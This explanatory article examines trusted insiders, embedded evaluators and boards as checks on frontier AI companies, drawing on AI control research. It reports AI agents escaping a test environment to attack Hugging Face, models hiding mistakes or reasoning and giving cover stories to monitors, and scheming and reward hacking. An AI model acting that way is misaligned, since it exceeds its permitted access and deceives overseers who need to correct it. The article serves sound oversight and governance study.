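# Keeping trusted people in key positions as a safeguard during the transition to advanced AI

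## What the plan is and what it is meant to prevent

Some plans for advanced AI would place trustworthy, well-informed people wherever companies and governments make decisions about powerful AI, so that if development goes wrong, someone close to the decision can give warning, delay it, refuse to carry it out or stop it. Most of these decisions fall to frontier AI companies (the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They decide whether to train a model, whether to release it, and whether to use it on their own projects, which is called internal deployment. Internal deployment often begins well before a model's public release, and some models may never be released.

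A key position is a post from which a person can see, delay, refuse or stop an important decision about advanced AI. A trusted insider is someone in such a post whom others rely on to act if AI development goes wrong. The strongest posts carry halt authority, the formal power to stop a model's training, internal use or release. Many key positions are much weaker, such as that of an engineer who can only refuse to work on a launch.

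The plan is a set of separate proposals, with no single designer and no organisation running it. Some AI safety researchers want more safety-minded staff at AI companies, and one scenario explores what about ten such people could do at a careless one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about people losing influence to AI step by step, treats soldiers and police as a check on governments, because a government depends on them to stay in power and cannot safely antagonise them. The proposals share the reasoning that a rule or technical safeguard does little unless somebody notices that it has failed and is prepared to act. Amodei (2026) makes this point about his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that keeping control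 of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

### What counts as going wrong

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as routes to an AI catastrophe, and argues that they may have different causes and need different safeguards. The proposals to keep trusted people in key positions are meant to prevent three failures that cut across these categories: a misaligned system escaping control, a company continuing despite warnings, and a small group using AI to seize power.

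Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed them to attack it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic harm. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

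A company can also see a danger and carry on, because a rival may be close behind and delay costs money. OpenAI's response to the incident shows that a company can stop itself, but that stopping is expensive. The company paused one stage of training on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and reported significant cost and delay to its research. But it did this after its agents had attacked another firm, and the purpose of a trusted insider would be to make such a pause happen sooner.

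An AI system used to seize power may work exactly as the people controlling it intend. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, argues that coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, while one that relied on highly advanced AI might need only a few. Companies could develop abilities in intelligence analysis and cyberattack that have belonged to states, without the checks that democracies place on states. In a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. There is no recorded case to examine, so the argument rests on reasoning about how much human help a coup requires. It depends on whether plotters could manage with so little help, and whether any of the few people they still needed would be honest.

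The insider's relationship to the chief executive depends on the failure. When a system is escaping control, the chief executive is probably an ally who lacks information. When the company is pressing on, the chief executive is the person to persuade or overrule. In a seizure of power, the chief executive may be the plotter, with control over passwords, the budget and dismissals. A post that guards well against one failure may therefore be useless against another. One failure can also lead to another, as when a company in a hurry is more likely to miss signs of misalignment.

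### The difference from a human in the loop

Laws and company policies often promise a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines the term as covering people who actively take part in operating a system by giving feedback, checking outputs, making decisions or labelling data. In its narrow sense, it means a person who approves individual outputs, such as one loan or one diagnosis at a time. The EU's AI Act goes further than this narrow sense and expects human overseers to be able to spot anomalies, override the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

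A trusted person in a key position deals with whether to train, run or release an AI system at all. A bank clerk who approves loans has a narrower role, since she can accept or reject a model's individual recommendations but does not decide whether the bank should keep using it. The trusted person is closer to the human "on the loop", whom *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes as standing outside a process that runs by default, with the ability to veto, change or override it. Here the process is a training run or a launch, and the trusted person faces colleagues, investors and customers who want it to continue.

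Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control means acting before or during a system's operation to prevent failure. Oversight means working through policy and governance, or finding and correcting failures afterwards. They note that oversight intended to prevent harm ultimately needs control. An evaluator who can only write reports is therefore useful to the extent that somebody with control reads the reports and acts on them.

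Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision adds only a "veneer" of oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight", meaning that the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. The same can happen to people in key positions. A board voting on a safety summary that no director can check is not much better placed than such a reviewer. The risk grows with handoff, the passing of trust or decisions from people to AI systems, because formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cautions.

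### Four conditions

For a trusted insider to make a difference, four things have to hold:

1. The person learns of the problem.
2. The person has the power to act on it.
3. The person can act in time.
4. Nobody can remove the person first.

Suppose that a week before a release, a safety lead at a frontier AI company receives worrying test results: in a handful of runs, the new model hid a mistake from the people checking its work. She knows this only because the test belonged to her team and somebody sent her the odd runs along with the averages. Depending on the company's release rules, she may be able to hold up the launch by refusing to sign off, or she may only be able to write a memo. A week may be enough to repeat the tests and reach the board. But if engineers have already been using the model internally for two months, she needed the results before that use began. Even if the launch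 requires her signature, the chief executive may be able to move her to another project and have her deputy sign the next day. The results could also be a fluke, in which case the delay costs the company money and she loses some credibility for the next warning.

In the Hugging Face incident, knowledge and power were in different parts of OpenAI. A team there saw early signs of the agents' behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a first security incident on 5 July were unaware of part of what had been happening and did not see its significance, and the tests resumed. Within a week, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since said that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders were in an even worse position. No rule required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out, and the three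 outside researchers who investigated the agents' behaviour worked from information that the company chose to share.

Perez found no American law specific to AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system, and no frontier developer's safety framework that provides for halting a model already running. He also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded independently, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where somebody could have stopped an informational or economic harm, such as fraud, they mostly lacked legal authority. With physical harms and with agentic systems, which take actions on their own, they mostly lacked the technical means. Few of these cases resemble a decision inside a frontier company, so the percentages do not apply there, but the distinction between authority and technical means does, because the authority to halt agents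 is of little use if they are running somewhere its holder cannot reach.

Having enough time to act may be the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it covered those tests. That is plenty of time for an on-call engineer to respond, but very little for a board. OpenAI's new rules specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI ultimately wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic, so it evidently expects some failures to unfold faster than people can respond.

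Research on human oversight has produced a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. Both lists include power and knowledge, but the paper's list does not cover removal of the overseer. This may be because its examples are people who watch over a factory robot or an admissions tool, where nobody has much motive to remove them, whereas a trusted insider may have to act against an employer. Kasneci and Kasneci come closer to the insider's situation when they write that reviewers need expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection.

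Fitting intentions also matter, but the four conditions leave them out. Perez recounts an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, in which a man lay caught in an escalator while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The riders could see the trouble, had the time and the power to stop the escalator using a marked button beside them, and were not about to be removed, yet it ran until a transit employee stopped it. The man later died. Proposals for trusted insiders address this problem by choosing people who will want to act, so they depend heavily on choosing the right people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the work of Sterz and colleagues, suggests that job design can also help, since people who find the work meaningful are more likely to have the right intentions.

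### The positions

The proposals cover five kinds of position. The entries describe the usual case, since what a person in each position can see and do varies with the company, the contract and the country.

| Position | What the person can see | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Test results, internal use of models and launch plans, within their own area | Warn managers or outsiders; refuse work or a signature; in a few senior posts, halt a run or a release |
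| Embedded evaluators | Much of what employees see, as far as the company grants access | Check safety practices and report incidents; halt something only if the company or the law gives them that power |
| Board members or trustees | What executives, committees and advisers report to them | Question, order a review, replace executives; block a decision where the company's rules allow it |
| Officials | What companies disclose under law or by agreement, and what government testers find | Ask for a delay, restrict access under existing law, refuse to approve or carry out a measure |
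| Soldiers | Their orders and the immediate effects; little of how a model was made | Refuse an unlawful order and withhold the force that a seizure of power needs |

Company staff tend to know the most but have the least formal power. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for an outside body, and are meant to share staff-level knowledge with people outside. They depend on employee-like access, meaning they can use systems, see documents and talk to people about as freely as employees can. If the company grants this access, it can also narrow it, and an evaluator who wants to keep it may gradually come to serve the company's interests, which is known as capture.

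Boards have more authority but see less. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, was overseeing the company's review, but this oversight came after the event. Manheim and Homewood cite management research that found boards cannot handle control, monitoring and oversight all at once, so directors probably cannot be relied on to catch a dangerous training run in progress.

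In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Officials had repurposed an export-control measure to issue the order. The episode showed that they could abruptly stop a product used by a very large number of people, but the two sides disputed whether officials knew enough to use that power well.

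The plan includes soldiers to guard against a seizure of power, though they can do almost nothing about a misaligned model in a company's data centre. When enough soldiers have refused to take part in a seizure of power, their refusal has historically been decisive. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that automation could weaken this check, because a government with autonomous military units and AI surveillance needs fewer people to obey it.

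## Placing safety-minded staff inside AI companies

Employees are the trusted insiders closest to the models, but what they can achieve depends on how seriously their employer takes the danger. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes four levels of caution an AI company might show. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned.

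- At the most cautious level, a company works to a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe enough to use. Shlegeris takes this to mean a chance of less than 1% that the company's AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model tries hard to subvert the safety measures.
- A "rushed reasonable developer" wants to be careful but is in too much of a hurry to do it well.
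- A "rushed unreasonable developer" is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an "existential war", a developer is fighting for survival and would as soon risk an AI takeover as lose to its enemy.

Shlegeris doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to the safety-case standard. His scenario is about a rushed unreasonable developer.

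### Ten worried employees at a careless company

Ten people at the imagined company are seriously worried about a catastrophe from misalignment. Their employer occasionally talks about AI risk but does little about misalignment and even less about scheming, in which a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other aims. The ten cannot order a halt, but like staff at many startups, they are free to build things nobody asked for as long as they stay out of other people's way.

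The ten safety-minded staff could gather concrete evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, put safety measures in place, or do research towards a model that people could reasonably trust with more of the work. Shlegeris concentrates on the safety measures. Because the ten have little political capital, the company will keep them only while that is easier than firing them. Their measures therefore have to be cheap and very easy for colleagues to comply with. If a measure slows down another team, the company will drop it. The ten can build complicated tools for their own use, but anything that affects other people's work has to be simple.

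Shlegeris finds it "scarily plausible" that something like this will happen. A careless company might have a clear lead, or several companies might be roughly level, in which case at least some would probably be careless. He expects many more worried people outside such a company than inside it, and wants the outsiders to do research that the ten can use. If a careless company leads, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize this research over reducing the risks from their own models.

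He concludes that "ten is much better than zero", and that every major developer should have at least a few people who would work hard on misalignment with a minimal budget. He thinks they could reduce the risk substantially if they were really thoughtful, but he doesn't estimate by how much. By the four conditions for a trusted insider, the ten are well placed to learn of a problem but have little power to stop it. They can make an escape less likely and produce evidence for someone with more authority.

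### The dispute over computing power

Much safety work needs computing power, which everyone else at the company wants too. At a company with about 1,000 researchers, ten people would get 1% of the computing power if each researcher had an equal share. Shlegeris imagines them with 3%. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise his estimate to that figure argued that colleagues would see reasons besides safety for much of what the ten wanted to do, such as monitoring how staff use models internally or training a model to give forecasts and advice.

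Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, started from the same 1% but adjusted it down. He argued that safety teams use less computing power than the teams making models more capable, and that the company must see the safety teams' work as less useful, or its other researchers would already be doing it. He guessed 0.3%, or about 1% if the ten people were unusually well chosen. At a company with 100,000 AI chips, 3% would be 3,000 chips and 0.3% would be 300.

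OpenAI's record supports the lower figure. In 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power secured up to then, spread over four years. This amounts to 5% of that computing power a year, which falls to 2.5% of the company's total once the total has doubled, so Shlegeris's 3% may be more generous than this widely reported promise. The team lasted less than a year, and Fortune (2024) reported that it never got the promised resources. OpenAI had called the team vital, so a company that considered such work less important would presumably give it fewer resources.

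The tenfold gap between the estimates matters less than it seems, because Shah thinks people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. He is more worried about getting colleagues to cooperate.

### Other objections

Shah's main objection was that "approximately zero" useful measures leave everyone else's work untouched, since even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. Another commenter agreed, adding that people in a rushed company move on as soon as something just about works, and that anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. A defender of the scenario replied that the ten would deal mostly with internal deployment, and that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. The one exception Shah allowed was monitoring internal use of models after the fact, which the ten could probably do, particularly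 if the same analysis produced information the company wanted.

A different commenter raised three further problems. The first was that the company might stop its teams from sharing information, so the ten could not inspect risky work themselves and would have to persuade somebody on each team to inspect it. Shah answered that no one has to plan this, since information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. His answer makes the problem look worse, because it would then affect well-meaning companies too. His answer also fits what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

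The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment are troublemakers, and stop hiring them. OpenAI had not done this by February 2026, when it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The commenter's last worry is the hardest to answer. As AI replaces staff, it becomes more practical for leaders who fear leaks, or who want to seize power, to run the decisive project in secret with a small trusted group that excludes the ten. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). There is no public evidence that any company has a secret team of this kind, but ten employees with a small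 budget would have little chance of finding one.

The results also depend heavily on who the ten are. Shah thought ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much, and someone replying to him agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

### What has happened since

Most of the large companies have more than ten people working on safety. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Olson estimated that roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work on safety. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, while xAI reportedly had two or three, fewer than the ten in Shlegeris's pessimistic scenario. The count is only a rough guide because it doesn't define "safety", so it may include people who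 moderate content or write policy but are nothing like the ten Shlegeris describes.

The larger teams have not been stable. Superalignment's two leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI in 2024, and Leike said the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Johannes Heidecke, who left in July 2026, was the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Leike and at least one of the others went to Anthropic. Shlegeris wants a few worried people at every major developer, but when they leave a company they distrust for one they trust more, they end up concentrated where he thinks an extra person adds least.

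OpenAI has also reorganised its safety work several times. Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that the company closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved the seven staff elsewhere. Despite its name, the team promoted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity, so the closure did not end the company's technical work on alignment. In the same month, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned.

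OpenAI made deeper changes in July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president as Heidecke left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the aim was to involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month. OpenAI denied this, saying that research leaders for each kind of risk now report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks.

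There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out like this. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may notice more. The drawback is that no single team sees the whole picture. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company calls critical, so somebody there could still hold a model back. The company has not said who made the decision, so it can't be credited to either the old structure or the new one.

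Events since then suggest that Shlegeris may have underestimated some employees' power. The best AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered a few of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how they have used this bargaining power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash.

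These researchers have leverage because the company needs them to build its models, whereas Shlegeris's ten are protected only because tolerating them causes the company little trouble. A safeguard that depends on staff would therefore be stronger if some of the worried people were among those the company most needs. However, Curi's examples are mostly about political positions and donations, and in none of them researchers stopped a training run or a release. Staff can use the same leverage against a safeguard, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when most of them threatened to quit unless the board brought back the chief executive it had dismissed.

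The largest collective action by employees came on 28 July 2026, when staff at frontier AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE reported 1,134 signatures on the first day (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

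The letter is weak evidence that staff will defy their employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI supported work on such tools. The signatories also asked for the ability to slow down later, and did not ask their own companies to slow down now. Three months later, Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

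By late November, the worry had spread well beyond ten people. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

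The sources are anonymous and the article does not say how many employees "many" is, but it suggests that a shortage of worried people is no longer the main problem at these two companies. Staff there are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, almost no one but their own employees could see how the strongest models behave. Even they may not see it clearly, since Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a cover story to the people monitoring them.

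### Joining, staying or leaving

Someone who wants to be one of the ten should probably look first at how many safety staff the company already has. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few, though he says it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, because many people there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place anyway, so one more makes less difference. He still thinks it can be a good place to do research that other companies could use. An extra person therefore matters most at companies with few safety staff, but these are also the companies where such people least want to work. By his account, most of those who left AI companies over a lack of caution did so because they found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

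One commenter pointed out that the people who leave have seen from the inside whether their work was having any effect, so their leaving is some evidence that it was not. But they may equally have left for ordinary reasons, such as a poor performance review, and cited safety because it was more flattering.

Critics' more basic objection is that safety staff can make a careless company more dangerous. Their presence reassures politicians and the public that experts have the risks under control. A reputation for safety also helps the company recruit people who may then make its models more powerful. Safety research can itself speed up AI development, since a model that reliably does what people want is a better product. On this view, the whole race depends on the cooperation of alignment researchers, and policymakers would take notice if those researchers all resigned and said why.

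Defenders of staying doubt that a mass resignation of safety-minded staff would stop companies from reassuring politicians. Much of ordinary model training is getting a model to do what people want, and a company could still present that work as alignment research. It could also replace the staff who left with people who worry less. Those who stay can influence the colleagues they work with every day, keep a written record of internal warnings, and report reckless conduct that outsiders would never see.

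The value of placing a safety-minded employee inside an AI company depends heavily on whether she can speak honestly. If she may give interviews only on the condition that she never says she would rather the whole industry stopped, she will appear to have a confidence in the company that she does not have. Defenders reply that any large company restricts what its staff tell the press, and that its press office has little to do with how engineers treat a safety warning. She could instead argue her case in internal memos and staff-wide discussions, where the people she most needs to persuade will read it. This is a fair answer about changing the company, but it does not help outsiders who take her public silence for approval.

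Anthropic's staff had some freedom to speak in September 2026. Its head of alignment wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", though the company's chief executive had just made a similar case. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, went further on 9 September, when he resigned and publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns and kept their jobs, according to Curi. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, but the heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown then, so it is hard to say how much of the attention was due to Coxon.

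A public resignation can reach people who would never see an internal memo. But each person can use it only once, and loses access to later test results. Coxon's case suggests that leaving and staying can reinforce each other, because colleagues who backed him from inside made his account harder to dismiss. A company can also lose the credibility it gains from safety-minded people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

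### Signs that a safety team has lost its influence

A team can keep its name and most of its staff long after it has stopped affecting decisions. A board member or evaluator can check for this by looking at what the team has changed, though most of the warning signs can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff see a model late | The date they first tested it against the date engineers began using it | The early versions were too weak to matter |
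| The team never changes anything | Runs and launches that it delayed or altered in the past year, and objections that managers overruled | Engineers fixed the problems before anyone had to object |
| Promised resources do not arrive | Computing power the team actually used, compared with what the company announced | The team could not yet use it all |
| Nobody can say who makes the final decision | The name of the person who can hold up the next launch | A reorganisation is still under way |
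| Other teams get exemptions | Safety measures that the company has dropped or waived, and who asked for this | The measure did not work |
| Senior people keep leaving | How many left within a year, and whether their successors have the same duties | Rivals offered them more money |

Late access is probably the most useful of these to check, because it involves two dates the company should already have. Checking it would also show whether OpenAI's merger of safety and research has achieved the purpose Chen gave for it. If safety staff now see models earlier than they did before July 2026, the merger has helped them, regardless of how it changed reporting lines.

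Departures from safety roles can be hard to interpret because people sometimes change jobs within the company. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI after the changes to Preparedness, but about five months after arriving to run the whole team, he moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. The Next Web notes that most people would consider the new job harder, and it may turn out to be more important. A count of resignations would miss this change, so it helps to ask who took over each of the old duties and whether that person can still delay a launch.

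Employees who leak concerns to journalists may have given up on raising them internally, but people also leak from companies with lively internal debate. It is a stronger sign of internal failure if outsiders learn of a serious problem before the company's safety staff do, or if the staff knew about it but could not get anyone to act.

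## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

Safety staff may have to criticise the company that pays them. An embedded evaluator does similar work inside the company but answers to an outside employer. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gives three reasons why this approach misses a great deal. First, some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The Hugging Face incident arose so early in development that no test of a final model could have caught it.

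Support for embedding grew quickly in September 2026. Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also publicly supported the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed agreements with several evaluators, on very different terms.

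### How an embedded evaluation works

The company and the outside evaluators first agree on what the evaluators will examine. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the terms of one such agreement in unusual detail. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to check its own models for misalignment. It wants to know how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task.

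Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the company's control over it: that training did not encourage subversion, that tough testing does not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Specific claims make it hard for a company to explain away a bad result. But evaluators may give no attention to a danger the company has made no claim about.

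Next, the evaluator and the company agree on access. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one used only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected test materials, many transcripts from past training and testing, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety cases. They work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. If they want to see more, they have to ask, and OpenAI decides. Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

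OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is understandable, because they will see some of the company's most valuable secrets, but it gives OpenAI a say in who will judge it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing power.

OpenAI receives a copy of Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, and can say publicly if the restrictions made a real difference to its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI announced in September also give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors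 should test*). A delay is sensible when a report describes an exploitable security hole, but less so when it describes a reckless decision.

Separate rules cover conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator over lunch that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer as a contact, the evaluator must involve the company before they can discuss it properly. Apollo cannot publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. These rules keep rumours out of the reports, but they prevent employees who are not approved contacts from raising concerns with an evaluator in confidence.

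When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other terms, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise it with the committee directly if that fails. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

### The agreements compared

| Evaluator | Team and time | What it examines | Money, publication and limits |
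|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access close to that of the company's own risk team | METR relies on donations; Anthropic cannot veto its risk analysis but can require redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays Accenture directly; each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
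| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unpaid; no public results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run, then OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access |
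| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model | Problems that show up inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has the access closest to what the companies promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has company hardware and office space, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot block METR from publishing its risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to redact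 certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Its largest commitment so far is to Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes plans for Accenture to test models and their safeguards, assess alignment, and try to make models misbehave so that Anthropic can fix the weaknesses.

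OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They mostly examine models during training and internal use, stages that outsiders rarely saw before. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can test checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during the run, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Goodfire's findings are instead mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

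### Where OpenAI falls short of its promise

OpenAI's evaluators do not have the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, called the evaluators' scopes very narrow and said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Von Arx asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

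These restrictions matter because evaluators may not know what to ask for. Official documents describe how a company's safety process should work, but evaluators can learn from staff messages who skipped a step and why. OpenAI's leaders missed the early signs of the Hugging Face incident, and an evaluator reading only the leaders' documents beforehand would have missed them too.

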